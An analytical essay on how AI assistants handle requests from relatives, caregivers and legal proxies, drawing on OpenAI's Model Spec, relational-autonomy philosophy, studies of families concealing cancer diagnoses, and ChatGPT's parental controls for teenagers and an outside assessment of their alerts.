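# Caregivers, families and legal proxies in decisions made with AI assistants

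## Whose approval an assistant seeks, and where other people come in

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, draft letters and increasingly run errands such as booking appointments, filling shopping baskets and keeping calendars. Companies build most of them to serve one account holder, but many of the decisions people bring to an assistant also involve somebody else. For example, an old man may settle his care with his children, or a court-appointed guardian may sign for an adult who cannot. Designers then have to decide how much weight the assistant should give to what the second person says. For some fifty years, moral philosophers have worked on the related question of when another person's influence helps someone run their own life and when it takes away their control over it.

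Suppose a man of 78 keeps his calendar with an assistant on his tablet. On Monday he tells it to keep him going to his Thursday swimming class and not to let him talk himself out of it. On Wednesday his daughter, who is visiting, picks up the tablet and tells the assistant in the same conversation to cancel Dad's swimming tomorrow because he's worn out. She is only the person typing, while he is both the account holder and the person served, meaning the person whose life the decision concerns. The assistant could cancel the class at once, refuse, or check with somebody first. If it checks, it needs to know whose approval to seek.

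The assistant should presumably seek the father's approval, but a bare yes from him may not be enough. What matters is his endorsement, meaning that he approves, on reflection, of a choice or of how an assistant influences it. The idea owes much to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to stay in the armchair, from second-order desires about which of those wants to act on. *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy* (Kempt, Colombo and Nagel, 2024) summarises Frankfurt's view as holding that a first-order desire is misguided or inauthentic when the person's own reflection does not back it. So the father can want to skip the class on Thursday morning without endorsing that wish. He might also be glad of a reminder the night before, but object, if he noticed, to an assistant that made the option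 to cancel hard to find or invented a story about how much the others would miss him. Nobody can endorse anything on his behalf, but other people can know a good deal about what he would endorse, and his daughter may know more about it than any calendar could show.

### The chain of command in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, gives every instruction a level of authority in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. Higher levels override lower ones. Root rules are at the top and come only from the rulebook and the policies it contains. Nobody can override them, and if two conflict, the model should default to inaction. System rules also come from OpenAI but can vary with the product or the user's age. Instructions from developers, the firms that build applications on the models, come next, followed by instructions from users.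 Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a request for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing.

The model's own earlier messages, the output of tools such as a web browser, and anything quoted inside a message have no authority. The model should ignore instructions it finds there unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one supersedes the earlier one.

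These rules work badly for the swimming class. The father's instruction on Monday and his daughter's on Wednesday both have user authority because they arrive through the same account. Hers is later, so it replaces his and the assistant cancels. If she had texted her father instead, and he had pasted her text into the chat as a quotation and asked what the assistant made of it, the same words would have had no authority. Her influence over the calendar therefore depends on whether she or her father is using the tablet. Each message has a field that records its source, but "user" in that field shows only which side of the conversation the text came from. The rules do let the model set aside an instruction that it suspects is mistaken, and the word "Dad" in the daughter's message is a fair clue that the account holder did not write it.

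OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons for the design. It argues that if models chose whom to obey based on a view of what is good for society, OpenAI would have to adjudicate morality very broadly. It adds that explicit rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, because the model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about the user's full situation. Both points have force when there is one user. When two people share a tablet, the second point counts against the design, because the rule that the latest message takes precedence applies even though the model cannot tell who is typing.

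OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), the company kept the chain of command's five levels but moved it into a section under the first of five values, faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". The additions have more to do with endorsement. The model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think, and may help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has made. It should also distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core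 values*.

One example in the new version comes close to the swimming class. A user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. Ordering it straight away and flatly refusing both count as violations. The model should ask whether he means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. That is sensible advice for one person who wants different things at different times. On the tablet, however, the model would be asking the daughter, who will say that this is an exception, even though the promise was one her father made to himself.

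The new text does cover other people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the value of care as attention to the circumstances of everyone the model's work affects. 日本時事新聞 adds that the model needs explicit permission before it causes side effects on others that go beyond social norms, and that it should encourage a user's ties to the people around them where this fits the user's goals. These provisions protect the daughter from harm and may lead the assistant to encourage her father to spend time with her. How much her opinion about his swimming should count is a separate question, which the philosophical literature addresses more fully.

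### Relational autonomy

Older accounts of autonomy resemble the single-user model. On these accounts, as Kempt and colleagues describe them, autonomy is an individual's capacity to make their own decisions, often with a claim against the undue influence of others. Good relationships are treated as something people form once they are already autonomous. Relational autonomy is the family of views on which relationships help to form, support or damage a person's ability to govern their own life. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) named these views and did much to shape them. Relational autonomy has since become a standard approach in writing on end-of-life and critical care, where patients rely heavily on people they trust.

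Its members disagree about how relationships contribute to autonomy. On a causal view, relationships produce the abilities that make up autonomy. Diana Meyers, for instance, argued in 1989 that people need social support to learn to examine the norms they have absorbed. A father who has talked his decisions over with his daughter for thirty years may be better at making them as a result, and he keeps that skill if she moves abroad. On a constitutive view, standing in the right relationships is part of being autonomous, much as having a landlord is part of being a tenant. If the daughter took control of his money, transport and tablet, he would immediately be less autonomous, even if nothing in his mind had changed and she had never refused him anything.

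Accounts of autonomy also differ on what people can autonomously want. In procedural accounts, whether a preference is autonomous depends on how the person came to it or how they hold it, whatever its content. Substantive accounts add limits on either the content of the preference or the circumstances in which the person lives.

### The deferential wife

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill described a woman he called the Deferential Wife. She wears what her husband likes, entertains the guests he picks and willingly moves to another city for his job, giving up friendships she considers less important. She is happy, but she doesn't defer in order to be happy, or in return for getting her way elsewhere. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does she ranks them below his. She believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family, though she doesn't think women are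 less able than men. Hill objected that she lacks self-respect because she fails to appreciate her standing as a moral equal. Later philosophers used her as a test case for autonomy, because she seems to endorse her subordination at every level of reflection.

The wife in Hill's example counts as autonomous on Frankfurt's account, since her higher-order desires support her lower ones. Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986) questions that account, pointing out that upbringing can shape a person's considered principles as easily as her cravings. A housewife's frustration and low spirits may therefore be a better guide to what she cares about than her stated belief in her role. Hill mentions no such frustration in his example. Friedman's later book, *Autonomy, Gender, Politics* (2003), does not restrict what a person can choose autonomously, so a woman can autonomously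 choose a subordinate life if she has reflected on what matters to her and would hold to it against some opposition.

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected, without distortion, on how she came to have it. Hill says almost nothing about how the wife in his example came by her belief, so we can't tell whether she passes this test. If she looked back over her upbringing and still recognised the belief as hers, she would be autonomous, even if the rest of us disliked the result.

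In *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), Andrea Westlund holds that autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. A wife who meets every challenge by reporting what her husband thinks fails this test because she is not speaking for herself. A wife who defends her deference with her own reasons, perhaps religious ones, passes even if those reasons are bad. The account is constitutively relational because it makes readiness to answer others part of autonomy itself, but it does not limit what an autonomous person may want.

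Marina Oshana and Natalie Stoljar both deny that the deferential wife's endorsement settles whether she is autonomous. Oshana's *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998) argues that autonomy depends on a person's actual circumstances, which must give her a real range of options and enough security against other people's power to run her own affairs. If the marriage gives her husband control over how she lives, the wife lacks autonomy, however gentle he is and however content she is. Stoljar's *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) discusses women whom the sociologist Kristin Luker had interviewed about the risks they took with contraception. Many had weighed costs and benefits with some care, so they would pass procedural tests of autonomy, but their reasoning relied partly on oppressive norms about how a decent woman behaves. Stoljar concludes that preferences based on such norms are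 not autonomous, and the deferential wife's belief about a woman's proper role is such a norm.

Christman, on the procedural side, objected in 2004 that if autonomy requires particular social relations, people who sincerely choose obedience, as some religious believers do, lose the respect we owe to those who direct their own lives. Defenders of the substantive view can reply that, on the procedural view, people would count as autonomous even if oppression were thorough enough to shape their reflection. Kempt and colleagues warn of a society in which each individual looks autonomous while many live in subjection. I find both objections hard to dismiss.

 

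The worries undermine each other less once we separate judging that someone lacks autonomy from making decisions for her. A stranger who thinks the deferential wife lacks autonomy has no more right to run her life than her husband does.

An assistant cannot inspect a marriage for Oshana's conditions, and Christman's require a life history. Westlund's test is the most practical, because an assistant can ask a person for her reasons in conversation. Kempt and colleagues say that when someone's relationships are oppressive, a machine designed to give her a moment for reflection can improve her decisions. But a test that relies on giving reasons can fail people who struggle to express them. A man who finds words slowly after a stroke, for example, may have excellent reasons that he doesn't give. Kempt and colleagues note a similar problem in individualistic accounts, which demand such sophisticated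 self-reflection that most people would fall short.

The father may himself be deferential. Suppose he tells the assistant to do whatever his daughter thinks best. Under the 2025 rules, he has delegated authority to her, and the assistant may follow her messages. Friedman would want to know whether he has thought about it, and Westlund would want to know whether he can explain why. He might answer that she is better with dates and he'd rather spend the effort on his garden, which is a good reason. If he says instead that she gets angry when he argues, his instruction is poor evidence of what he endorses. Researchers who study coercive control, a pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats or restriction by which one person dominates another, treat that kind of fear as a warning sign.

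### Four ways a relative's words can count

The chain of command classifies words by the channel they arrive through. To answer the daughter well, an assistant also has to work out what role her words play, and there are at least four possibilities.

Her message may be evidence of what her father wants. The assistant should treat "He told me this morning that he can't face it" as testimony, considering how directly she knows the facts and whether she has a stake in the answer. An example with invented figures shows how much the stake matters. Suppose the assistant initially sees a 30% chance that he wants to skip the class. If his daughter would report this nine times in ten when it was true and twice in ten when it was false, her report raises the probability to about 66%. If she dreads the drive to the pool, and would say the same six times in ten even when he wanted to go, the probability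 rises only to about 39%. In either case, her report matters less once he can speak for himself, and the assistant should ask him, especially as his own instruction from Monday conflicts with her report.

She may instead be a supporter, someone who helps a person understand, make or communicate a decision that remains that person's own. Kempt and colleagues give a toy example that shows what such help can change. Someone choosing health insurance puts the chance of illness at 20% and scores the possible outcomes as follows.

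| | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|
| Premium plan | 6 | 3 |
| Basic plan | 4 | 5 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 |

Weighting each score by its likelihood puts going without insurance first, with 8.0 against 4.8 for the basic plan and 3.6 for the premium one. If a daughter who sat in on the clinic appointments points out that the risk is nearer 60%, the premium plan comes first, with 4.8 against 4.4 for the basic plan and 4.0 for no insurance, though none of her father's preferences has changed. If she told him that he ought to dread an uninsured illness more than he does, she would be trying to change the scores, which represent his values. She could also press him to be more cautious. A person who looks only at the worst outcome takes the basic plan, which never scores below 4. Arguments about values and caution are common in families and often do good, but they give the assistant more reason to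 check that he agrees on reflection. Kempt and colleagues call the question of which outside influences are legitimate a critical open issue for relational accounts. With the swimming class, the assistant can give father and daughter the same information, such as whether a gentler session runs on Fridays, and then let him choose.

Sometimes the daughter is making a claim of her own, such as "I can't drive him on Thursdays any more." This isn't evidence about whether he wants to swim, but it is a good reason for something to change, and she needs nobody's endorsement to stop driving. Caregivers, usually unpaid relatives or friends who help a person with daily life, have their own jobs and health problems, and an assistant that treated them only as sources of information about someone else's wishes would be unfair to them. Her claim limits what she has to do but doesn't cancel his class, so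 the assistant should tell him that he no longer has a lift and look for a bus, a neighbour or another day.

Or she may claim authority to decide, saying "I have power of attorney, so cancel it." The assistant, or the company behind it, then has to establish whether she is a legal proxy, someone the law allows to decide for another, rather than weigh her credibility or convenience. It also has to establish whether her power covers swimming lessons, which is a matter for the law of capacity and guardianship. Knowing his password or being right about what he wants doesn't give her that power, and she could hold it and still be wrong about what he wants.

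People rarely separate what they report about someone else from what they want for themselves. When the daughter writes "He's worn out and I can't keep driving him", she does both, and she may well believe that his tiredness is her whole reason. The two can be even harder to separate when several relatives instruct the same assistant. The assistant also shouldn't assume the worst of whoever is typing. The father may be sitting beside her without his glasses, dictating the message, and a demand for proof would then insult them both. The class is a day away, so there is time for a short question. The assistant can mention that he asked on Monday to be kept to it, and ask whether he is there to say what he'd like to do. If he is asleep in the next room, it can leave the booking alone until he wakes, and meanwhile ask his daughter whether the trouble is his tiredness or the drive.

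## A family asks that a patient not be told the diagnosis

Asking the father would settle the swimming example, but relatives who ask a doctor to keep a cancer diagnosis from a patient want to prevent that conversation, usually for the patient's own sake. They worry that she will lose hope, or that she will refuse treatment to spare the family the bill. Their claim is probably stronger than in any other decision about a competent adult, because doctors in much of the world agree to such requests and some patients prefer that they do.

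*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) cites a 1961 survey in which 90% of American physicians did not tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them.

### A survey of 800 older people in Los Angeles

Blackhall and colleagues asked whether older people from different ethnic groups shared the new consensus. They interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four groups. The interviewers had the same ethnic background as their respondents, and the Korean and Mexican American respondents all chose to speak their native language. Respondents considered an imagined patient with incurable cancer that had spread, and said what the doctor should tell the patient and who should decide whether to use machines that would briefly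 prolong the patient's life.

| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Let the patient decide about life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of each group wanted the family to know, so the groups differed mainly over whether the patient should know as well. On life support, 57% of Korean Americans and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide. Ethnicity remained the strongest predictor of all three answers after the researchers adjusted for education and income.

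Opinion also varied considerably within each group. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers favoured telling the patient about the cancer, compared with 60% of the rest. Only 25% of Korean Americans aged 81 or over favoured it, compared with 52% of younger ones. A doctor who kept the diagnosis from every Korean American patient would have gone against the opinion of 47% of the Korean Americans surveyed. Blackhall and colleagues don't expect their figures to predict any one patient's attitude, and they advise doctors to ask. Alden (2022), in *Family involvement in medical decision making in Europe and the United States*, surveyed 2,750 people in five countries and similarly found that how much people wanted their families involved varied widely within each culture. It depended partly on how independent of others they considered themselves.

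The Los Angeles interviewers also asked about somebody else's illness, and people may answer differently about their own. Li, Walker and Nie (2025), in *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities*, report interviews from 2018 with 13 patients, 14 family caregivers and 9 health professionals in Tianjin and Beijing. Thinking as caregivers, most favoured letting the family control what a patient learns, but most wanted to know the truth and have a chance to decide when they imagined being the patient. They believed they could bear bad news but doubted that other people could. Thirty-six interviews can't show how common this pattern is, but if the Korean Americans in Los Angeles reasoned the same way, more than 47% of them would have wanted to know if they had cancer themselves.

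### What has changed since 1995

More recent surveys come from other countries, so they can't show how opinion has changed in Los Angeles. They suggest that many people now expect patients to learn the diagnosis, even where families have a large say. Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, surveyed 737 people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, between 2019 and 2021. About 90% thought a patient should learn she has cancer. Far fewer wanted her to hear a poor prognosis, and among clinicians only 7% did.

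In the group that Malli and colleagues label as patients, 84% favoured telling patients their diagnosis, yet 43% agreed that a doctor should withhold information when a relative asks. At least a quarter of the group must have given both answers, perhaps because they think patients should normally know but a family may make an exception. However, the label is misleading, because the study is about gynaecological cancer and the group includes 74 men. The group is also the same size as the patients and relatives combined, so some of the support for relatives' requests probably came from relatives.

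Families in China conceal cancer diagnoses more often than patients want. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 90% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while 50% of relatives chose to conceal it. The two figures come from different sets of studies. If both held for the same 100 families, 50 would be concealing the diagnosis but only about 10 patients would want them to, so at least 40 families, or four in five of those concealing it, would be acting against the patient's wishes. The estimates have wide margins of error, and using the values most favorable to the relatives lowers the minimum share of concealing families who act against the patient's wishes to about two in five.

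Patients who want to know their diagnosis can also want their relatives to help them make decisions. Omnicuris (2026), a site that summarises clinical research, describes a survey of 1,175 people in Belgium who imagined having skin cancer. Only 1.2% wanted their family to make the decisions, but 21.4% wanted to decide with relatives.

### Arguments for the family

Relatives most often defend secrecy by saying that it helps the patient. One of Li and colleagues' interviewees described an uncle with suspected stomach cancer who had stopped eating and could hardly walk. When his family told him that it was only gastritis, he said at once that he was hungry. Another interviewee's grandfather died within a month of travelling to Tianjin to see a doctor. Such stories explain why families are afraid, but the uncle really did have gastritis, and an illness serious enough to kill a man in a month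 can also stop him eating. The health professionals said that bad news rarely hastens death or drives a patient to suicide. Hu and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies in which disclosure did not harm patients' overall quality of life. Patients who know their diagnosis may differ in other ways from those who don't, so the review can't prove that telling them is harmless, but it gives little support to the families' fear.

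In *What About the Family?*, Hardwig (1990) argues that the interests of patients and family members deserve equal weight, whether or not those interests are medical. A patient's choice of treatment can use up a child's college money or make a spouse lose her job, and Hardwig objects that the usual ethic of patient autonomy ignores such losses. This is a serious argument for giving relatives a say in treatment, but a poor one for hiding the diagnosis. Hardwig expects patients to take responsibility for how their choices affect their families, and a patient who doesn't know how ill she is can't weigh those effects.

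In *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997), Ruiping Fan argues that Western and East Asian medicine have different principles of autonomy, not two ways of applying the same one. On his account, the Western principle gives the final say to the individual patient and lets her define her own good. The East Asian principle gives the final say to the patient and family together, assumes that they can recognise what is objectively good for her, and values harmonious dependence. On this view, a son who speaks to the doctor first is acting for a family that includes his mother, and accusing him of taking her decision away assumes that the decision was hers alone, which is the point in dispute.

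If Fan is right, a survey showing that individuals want to know their diagnosis doesn't refute the family's authority, because he thinks the decision belongs to the family as a whole. But it is hard to see how a family can decide together when the patient doesn't know there is anything to decide. The 41 relatives whom Hu and colleagues interviewed in Jiangsu province describe something closer to a hierarchy. In one family, the eldest uncle had the final say over what the grandmother would be told, and the brother who paid most of her bills agreed with him. In another, a child who wanted to tell their mother gradually gave way because their father forbade it. Hu and colleagues add that Confucian ethics values trustworthiness as well as harmony, so the tradition doesn't support only concealment.

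*Revisiting the Confucian Objections* disputes Fan's premise that the two principles have nothing in common. The article defends the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's version of respect for autonomy, and argues that it can accommodate family-based decisions once someone spells out what it requires in a particular setting. On this view, letting a woman's children handle everything is consistent with the principle if that is what she wants.

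### Pressure and concealment

Anita Ho also starts from the idea that relationships help to make people who they are. In *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?* (2008), she argues that involving relatives and considering their interests can promote a patient's agency, so family influence is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong. She concludes that if there is no abuse or neglect, clinicians should follow the patient's expressed wishes, which may well include a wish to please her family. *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!*, a discussion of a clinical case, similarly argues that a relative's telling a patient she can't give up now usually leaves her free to decide otherwise, whereas a credible threat may not.

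Concealment doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Loving relatives can hide a diagnosis without making any threats, but the patient then has no chance to argue, as she would if her son begged her to continue chemotherapy. Ho's rule also doesn't directly cover a patient who has expressed no wishes about her cancer because she doesn't know she has it.

One of the patients in Li and colleagues' study had acute myelogenous leukaemia. Her husband told her that she had "some problems" and would recover with infusions. Her doctor recommended a bone marrow transplant during each course of treatment, but she refused every time because she believed she wasn't ill enough to need one. After the fifth course she grew suspicious, found out the truth and accepted the transplant, more than a year after her diagnosis. Her husband had controlled the information while she made the decision, an arrangement that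 neither Fan's principle nor its Western rival supports. Even so, she told Li that when a patient has "a weak mind" the family should decide.

Other patients were hurt by the concealment. A woman shouted at her husband when she discovered he had lied about her cancer, and Li and colleagues heard similar feelings of abandonment from patients whose relatives or doctors had evaded their questions. Only three of the 13 patients had not received a truthful diagnosis at first, so the interviews provide little evidence of how often concealment causes such harm. They also could not include patients who died content without ever finding out, however many there were.

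### The caregiver's stake in the decision

Recent work in care ethics, an approach that starts from relationships of dependence, takes up Hardwig's concern for relatives. In *Models of Relational Medical Decision-Making*, Wightman and Campelia (2025) compare four approaches to decisions about life-sustaining technology at home, which depends on a caregiver's labour. They prefer one that values both the caregiving relationship and the people in it. *Centering Care as Normal and Valuable*, a commentary on their article by Stahl (2025), contrasts this care-centred model with the patient-centred one, in which a relative's opinion has only the weight the patient chooses to give it. Stahl would make the care-centred model standard whenever a decision requires substantial care from others.

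Stahl cites a study of terminally ill patients in which 44% wanted to share medical decisions with loved ones and only 6% wanted to rely on them completely. These figures support including relatives in the discussion much more than they support leaving the patient out. Stahl also notes that terminally ill patients worry a great deal about burdening their families. Relatives in China sometimes conceal a diagnosis because they fear the patient would refuse treatment to save them money. From Stahl's point of view, the patient's concern for her family is part of how she makes decisions, and her relatives would do better to discuss the burden with her.

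Secrecy is also hard on caregivers. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees told their mother that she had a lump in her stomach and would recover after surgery, while a sister, afraid of crying, left on the pretext of buying something. *Can Caregivers Ever Say No?*, another commentary on Wightman and Campelia, questions how freely caregivers can refuse their role and how well informed they are when they accept it. A daughter may likewise have little choice when the rest of the family wants her to help keep a diagnosis secret.

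### Asking the patient beforehand

Doctors can avoid guessing by asking the patient how much she wants to know and who should make decisions. If she prefers to leave the details to her son, she waives her right to the information, and the family-centred arrangement is her own choice. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, guidance on an aggressive brain cancer, applies this approach when relatives ask for secrecy. The doctor tells them that the team respects their values but will not lie, then asks the patient whether she would rather hear the information herself or have her family receive it and make the decisions.

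Fan could object that asking the patient only seems neutral, because it treats the family's authority as something the patient delegates, which is the Western view. A woman who has always thought of illness as a family matter may find the question strange. The objection has some force, but an unnecessary question would cause her only a little discomfort, whereas the woman with leukaemia lost more than a year because of a wrong guess.

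Timing is a bigger practical difficulty. A doctor who takes a patient aside after a scan to ask whether she likes to hear bad news has more or less told her that the news is bad. It works better to ask every patient routinely before any tests, but asking once isn't enough. A 40-year-old man quoted in *Culture sensitive care in oncology care settings in Jordan* sometimes wanted the doctor simply to say what to do, but wanted to ask questions when a decision was serious. One of Li's patients hoped to learn only a little at a time, and from her family, because hearing a terminal diagnosis from a doctor was like hearing a judge pass a death sentence. So a patient may want to know the diagnosis but not the odds, or want to hear the news from her daughter. She can also change her mind, so a doctor should answer when she asks, even if her waiver is on file.

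The patient's answer means little if a relative controls the conversation. In a Belgian focus group study, *Preferences and challenges regarding medical decision-making among patients with a migration background* (Yakhlaf, Vermijs and colleagues, 2025), a family doctor described a patient with cancer who spoke only through her children. The children insisted that she must not know and refused an intercultural mediator. Another doctor, who treated a man in a similar position, admitted having no idea what the man wanted. For such patients, the doctor needs an independent interpreter and some time without the family, though a patient may reasonably ask for her daughter to come back in.

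### A son asks an assistant to explain his mother's scan

Suppose a son copies his mother's scan report into his own account with an AI assistant and asks for a simple explanation that he can read aloud to her, without the word "cancer". He is the user, but the assistant is serving his mother. Unlike her doctor, it can't speak to her privately. If it refuses outright, she learns nothing more, and her son will probably write a less accurate explanation himself.

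The assistant can explain the full report to him, including what the scan leaves uncertain, since doctors often need a tissue sample before they can call a mass cancer. It can also write a version for his mother that doesn't use the word "cancer". That version could say that the scan shows a growth in her lung, that the doctors need a sample to find out what it is, and that she can ask them anything she likes. This would be true and would leave her free to find out more. Calling the growth an inflammation that will clear up by itself would be a lie, even if he wrote the sentence and only asked the assistant to correct the grammar. Families in Hu and colleagues' study used both kinds of wording, "a lump that needs further examination" and "inflammation that requires monitoring", and saw them as much the same kindness.

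A true but vague explanation can still do harm if the mother is about to make a decision. If she is deciding whether to have surgery her doctor has offered, she needs to know that the growth could kill her, whatever it is called. The assistant should tell the son this and decline to write anything that would lead her to think the operation is optional. It could tell him about the woman who refused five times, which may persuade him more than a lecture on patients' rights.

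The assistant should also ask the son how he knows that his mother would rather not be told the diagnosis. "She told us after Dad's illness that she'd never want to know" is good evidence. "She couldn't cope" is weaker, since most people in Li's interviews believed that others were less able to cope than they were. The Chinese figures are a reason to ask, but the assistant can't infer what this mother wants from them, or from her surname or the language she speaks at home.

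The request becomes more serious if the son wants the assistant to interpret at the hospital and leave out the diagnosis. The doctor would believe that the mother had heard it, and might accept her consent on that basis. Family doctors in the study by Yakhlaf and colleagues already complained that relatives filter what they translate. Filtering by an assistant would be harder to detect, because the doctor and the mother would both assume that a machine was neutral. The assistant should translate everything or tell them both that it isn't doing so.

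The mother may also pick up the tablet and ask whether she has cancer. By asking, she has expressed a wish that, on Ho's view, her son's earlier instruction can't override. An assistant that knows what is in the report must not deny it. But it doesn't have to give her the worst finding immediately, since she may be alone and 89% of the people in Malli and colleagues' survey preferred to receive such news face to face. It can ask whether she wants to go through the report now or would rather have her doctor or her son with her. If she wants to go through it now, the assistant should tell her what is in the report and what remains uncertain.

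Before any of this happens, the assistant may be most useful in helping the son find out what she wants. One of Hu and colleagues' interviewees waited until their mother's symptoms were under control, then asked whether she could accept it if she did not have long to live. She joked that of course she could, since otherwise the earth would have no room for everyone. In the conversation that followed, her child gradually told her the diagnosis.

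## Parents linked to a teenager's ChatGPT account

The son who wanted his mother's scan explained without the word "cancer" had no legal power over her. Parents are legally responsible for a 15-year-old, so an assistant has more reason to act on their wishes, even when the teenager disagrees. Linked accounts also tend to give parents information about their child, whereas the families in hospital controlled what the patient learned. Parents may learn from an alert something the teenager has told only ChatGPT.

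OpenAI lets a parent link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. Each has a separate login, which avoids the swimming class mix-up, in which a daughter's message counted as her father's. The teenager is both the account holder and the person served, but her parent can change how the assistant works for her. She can't reverse most of those changes while the accounts are linked.

*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, cites a census in which 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot. Parents don't always know that their children use them. In the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. About 12% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

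### From parental controls to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI built the system in stages and under pressure. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* mentions demands from lawmakers and bereaved parents, and several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to suicide and psychosis. In *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025), OpenAI said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom when these conflict.

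OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company admitted that it would sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, but said it preferred that to staying silent. It was also working out when to call the emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

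In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. The model should take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. According to Fox News, it should also avoid advice that helps teenagers hide risky behaviour from caregivers.

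These rules only help if OpenAI knows who is a teenager. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day they are active and their stated age. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age with a selfie (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI started telling linked parents when it banned a teenager's account for violent activity. The July note in *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish edition of its parental controls announcement, says these notices aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger.

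On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and settings within the ordinary app. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) says these apply automatically to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI also added Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode, and promised parents alerts about eating disorders.

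### How a parent and a teenager link accounts

Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation to link accounts, by email or phone number, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the settings the parent can then change.

| Setting | Default | What the parent can do |
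|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Turn off this one safeguard, leaving the other teen protections in place |
| Use of chats to improve OpenAI's models | On | Opt the teenager out |
| Saved memories | On in most regions | Stop ChatGPT using them |
| Health, which connects health data | On where available | Remove it, which deletes the synced data |
| Voice and image generation | On | Remove either one |
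| Study mode | Off | Make new chats start in tutoring mode |
| Study Hours | Off | Do the same, but only at set times |
| Quiet Hours | Off | Block ChatGPT altogether at set times |

The teenager can see these settings but can't change the ones her parent manages. Her parent can't read her conversations, and OpenAI's support staff won't give the parent a transcript.

OpenAI can alert a parent in three cases: when trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern, when they identify behaviour that may point to disordered eating, or when OpenAI deactivates the account over conversations about violence. In the first two cases, software flags the conversation and a person reviews it before OpenAI sends an alert. The parent receives an email, text message or phone notification that gives the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but doesn't quote what the teenager wrote.

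Either of them can end the link at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI tells her parent, and the alerts stop.

The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the teenager as 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that the company notifies her about a week beforehand and also tells her parent. OpenAI is still introducing these automatic transitions. After the change, she controls all her settings, and a parent who wants to link again needs her to accept a new invitation. The system can get her age wrong, and only she can correct it. A 16-year-old misidentified as 18 has little reason to correct the mistake if she is tired of Quiet Hours, and her parents can only ask her to.

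### What the Youth AI Safety Institute found

Between July and September 2026, the Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on test accounts, about half before the August launch and half after. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer a safe version. Some protections worked. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play and generally gave no instructions for self-harm.

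To test the alerts, the Institute's staff created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each one to a parent account. They then played four troubled teenagers, including a suicidal 14-year-old and a 16-year-old who was hiding her purging from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

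Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. One account produced two alerts from 990 prompts before the launch, and the other produced two from 450 prompts after it. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of the earlier prompts and 251 of the later ones warranted a crisis resource, so the accounts produced one alert for about every 271 such prompts before the launch and one for about every 126 after it.

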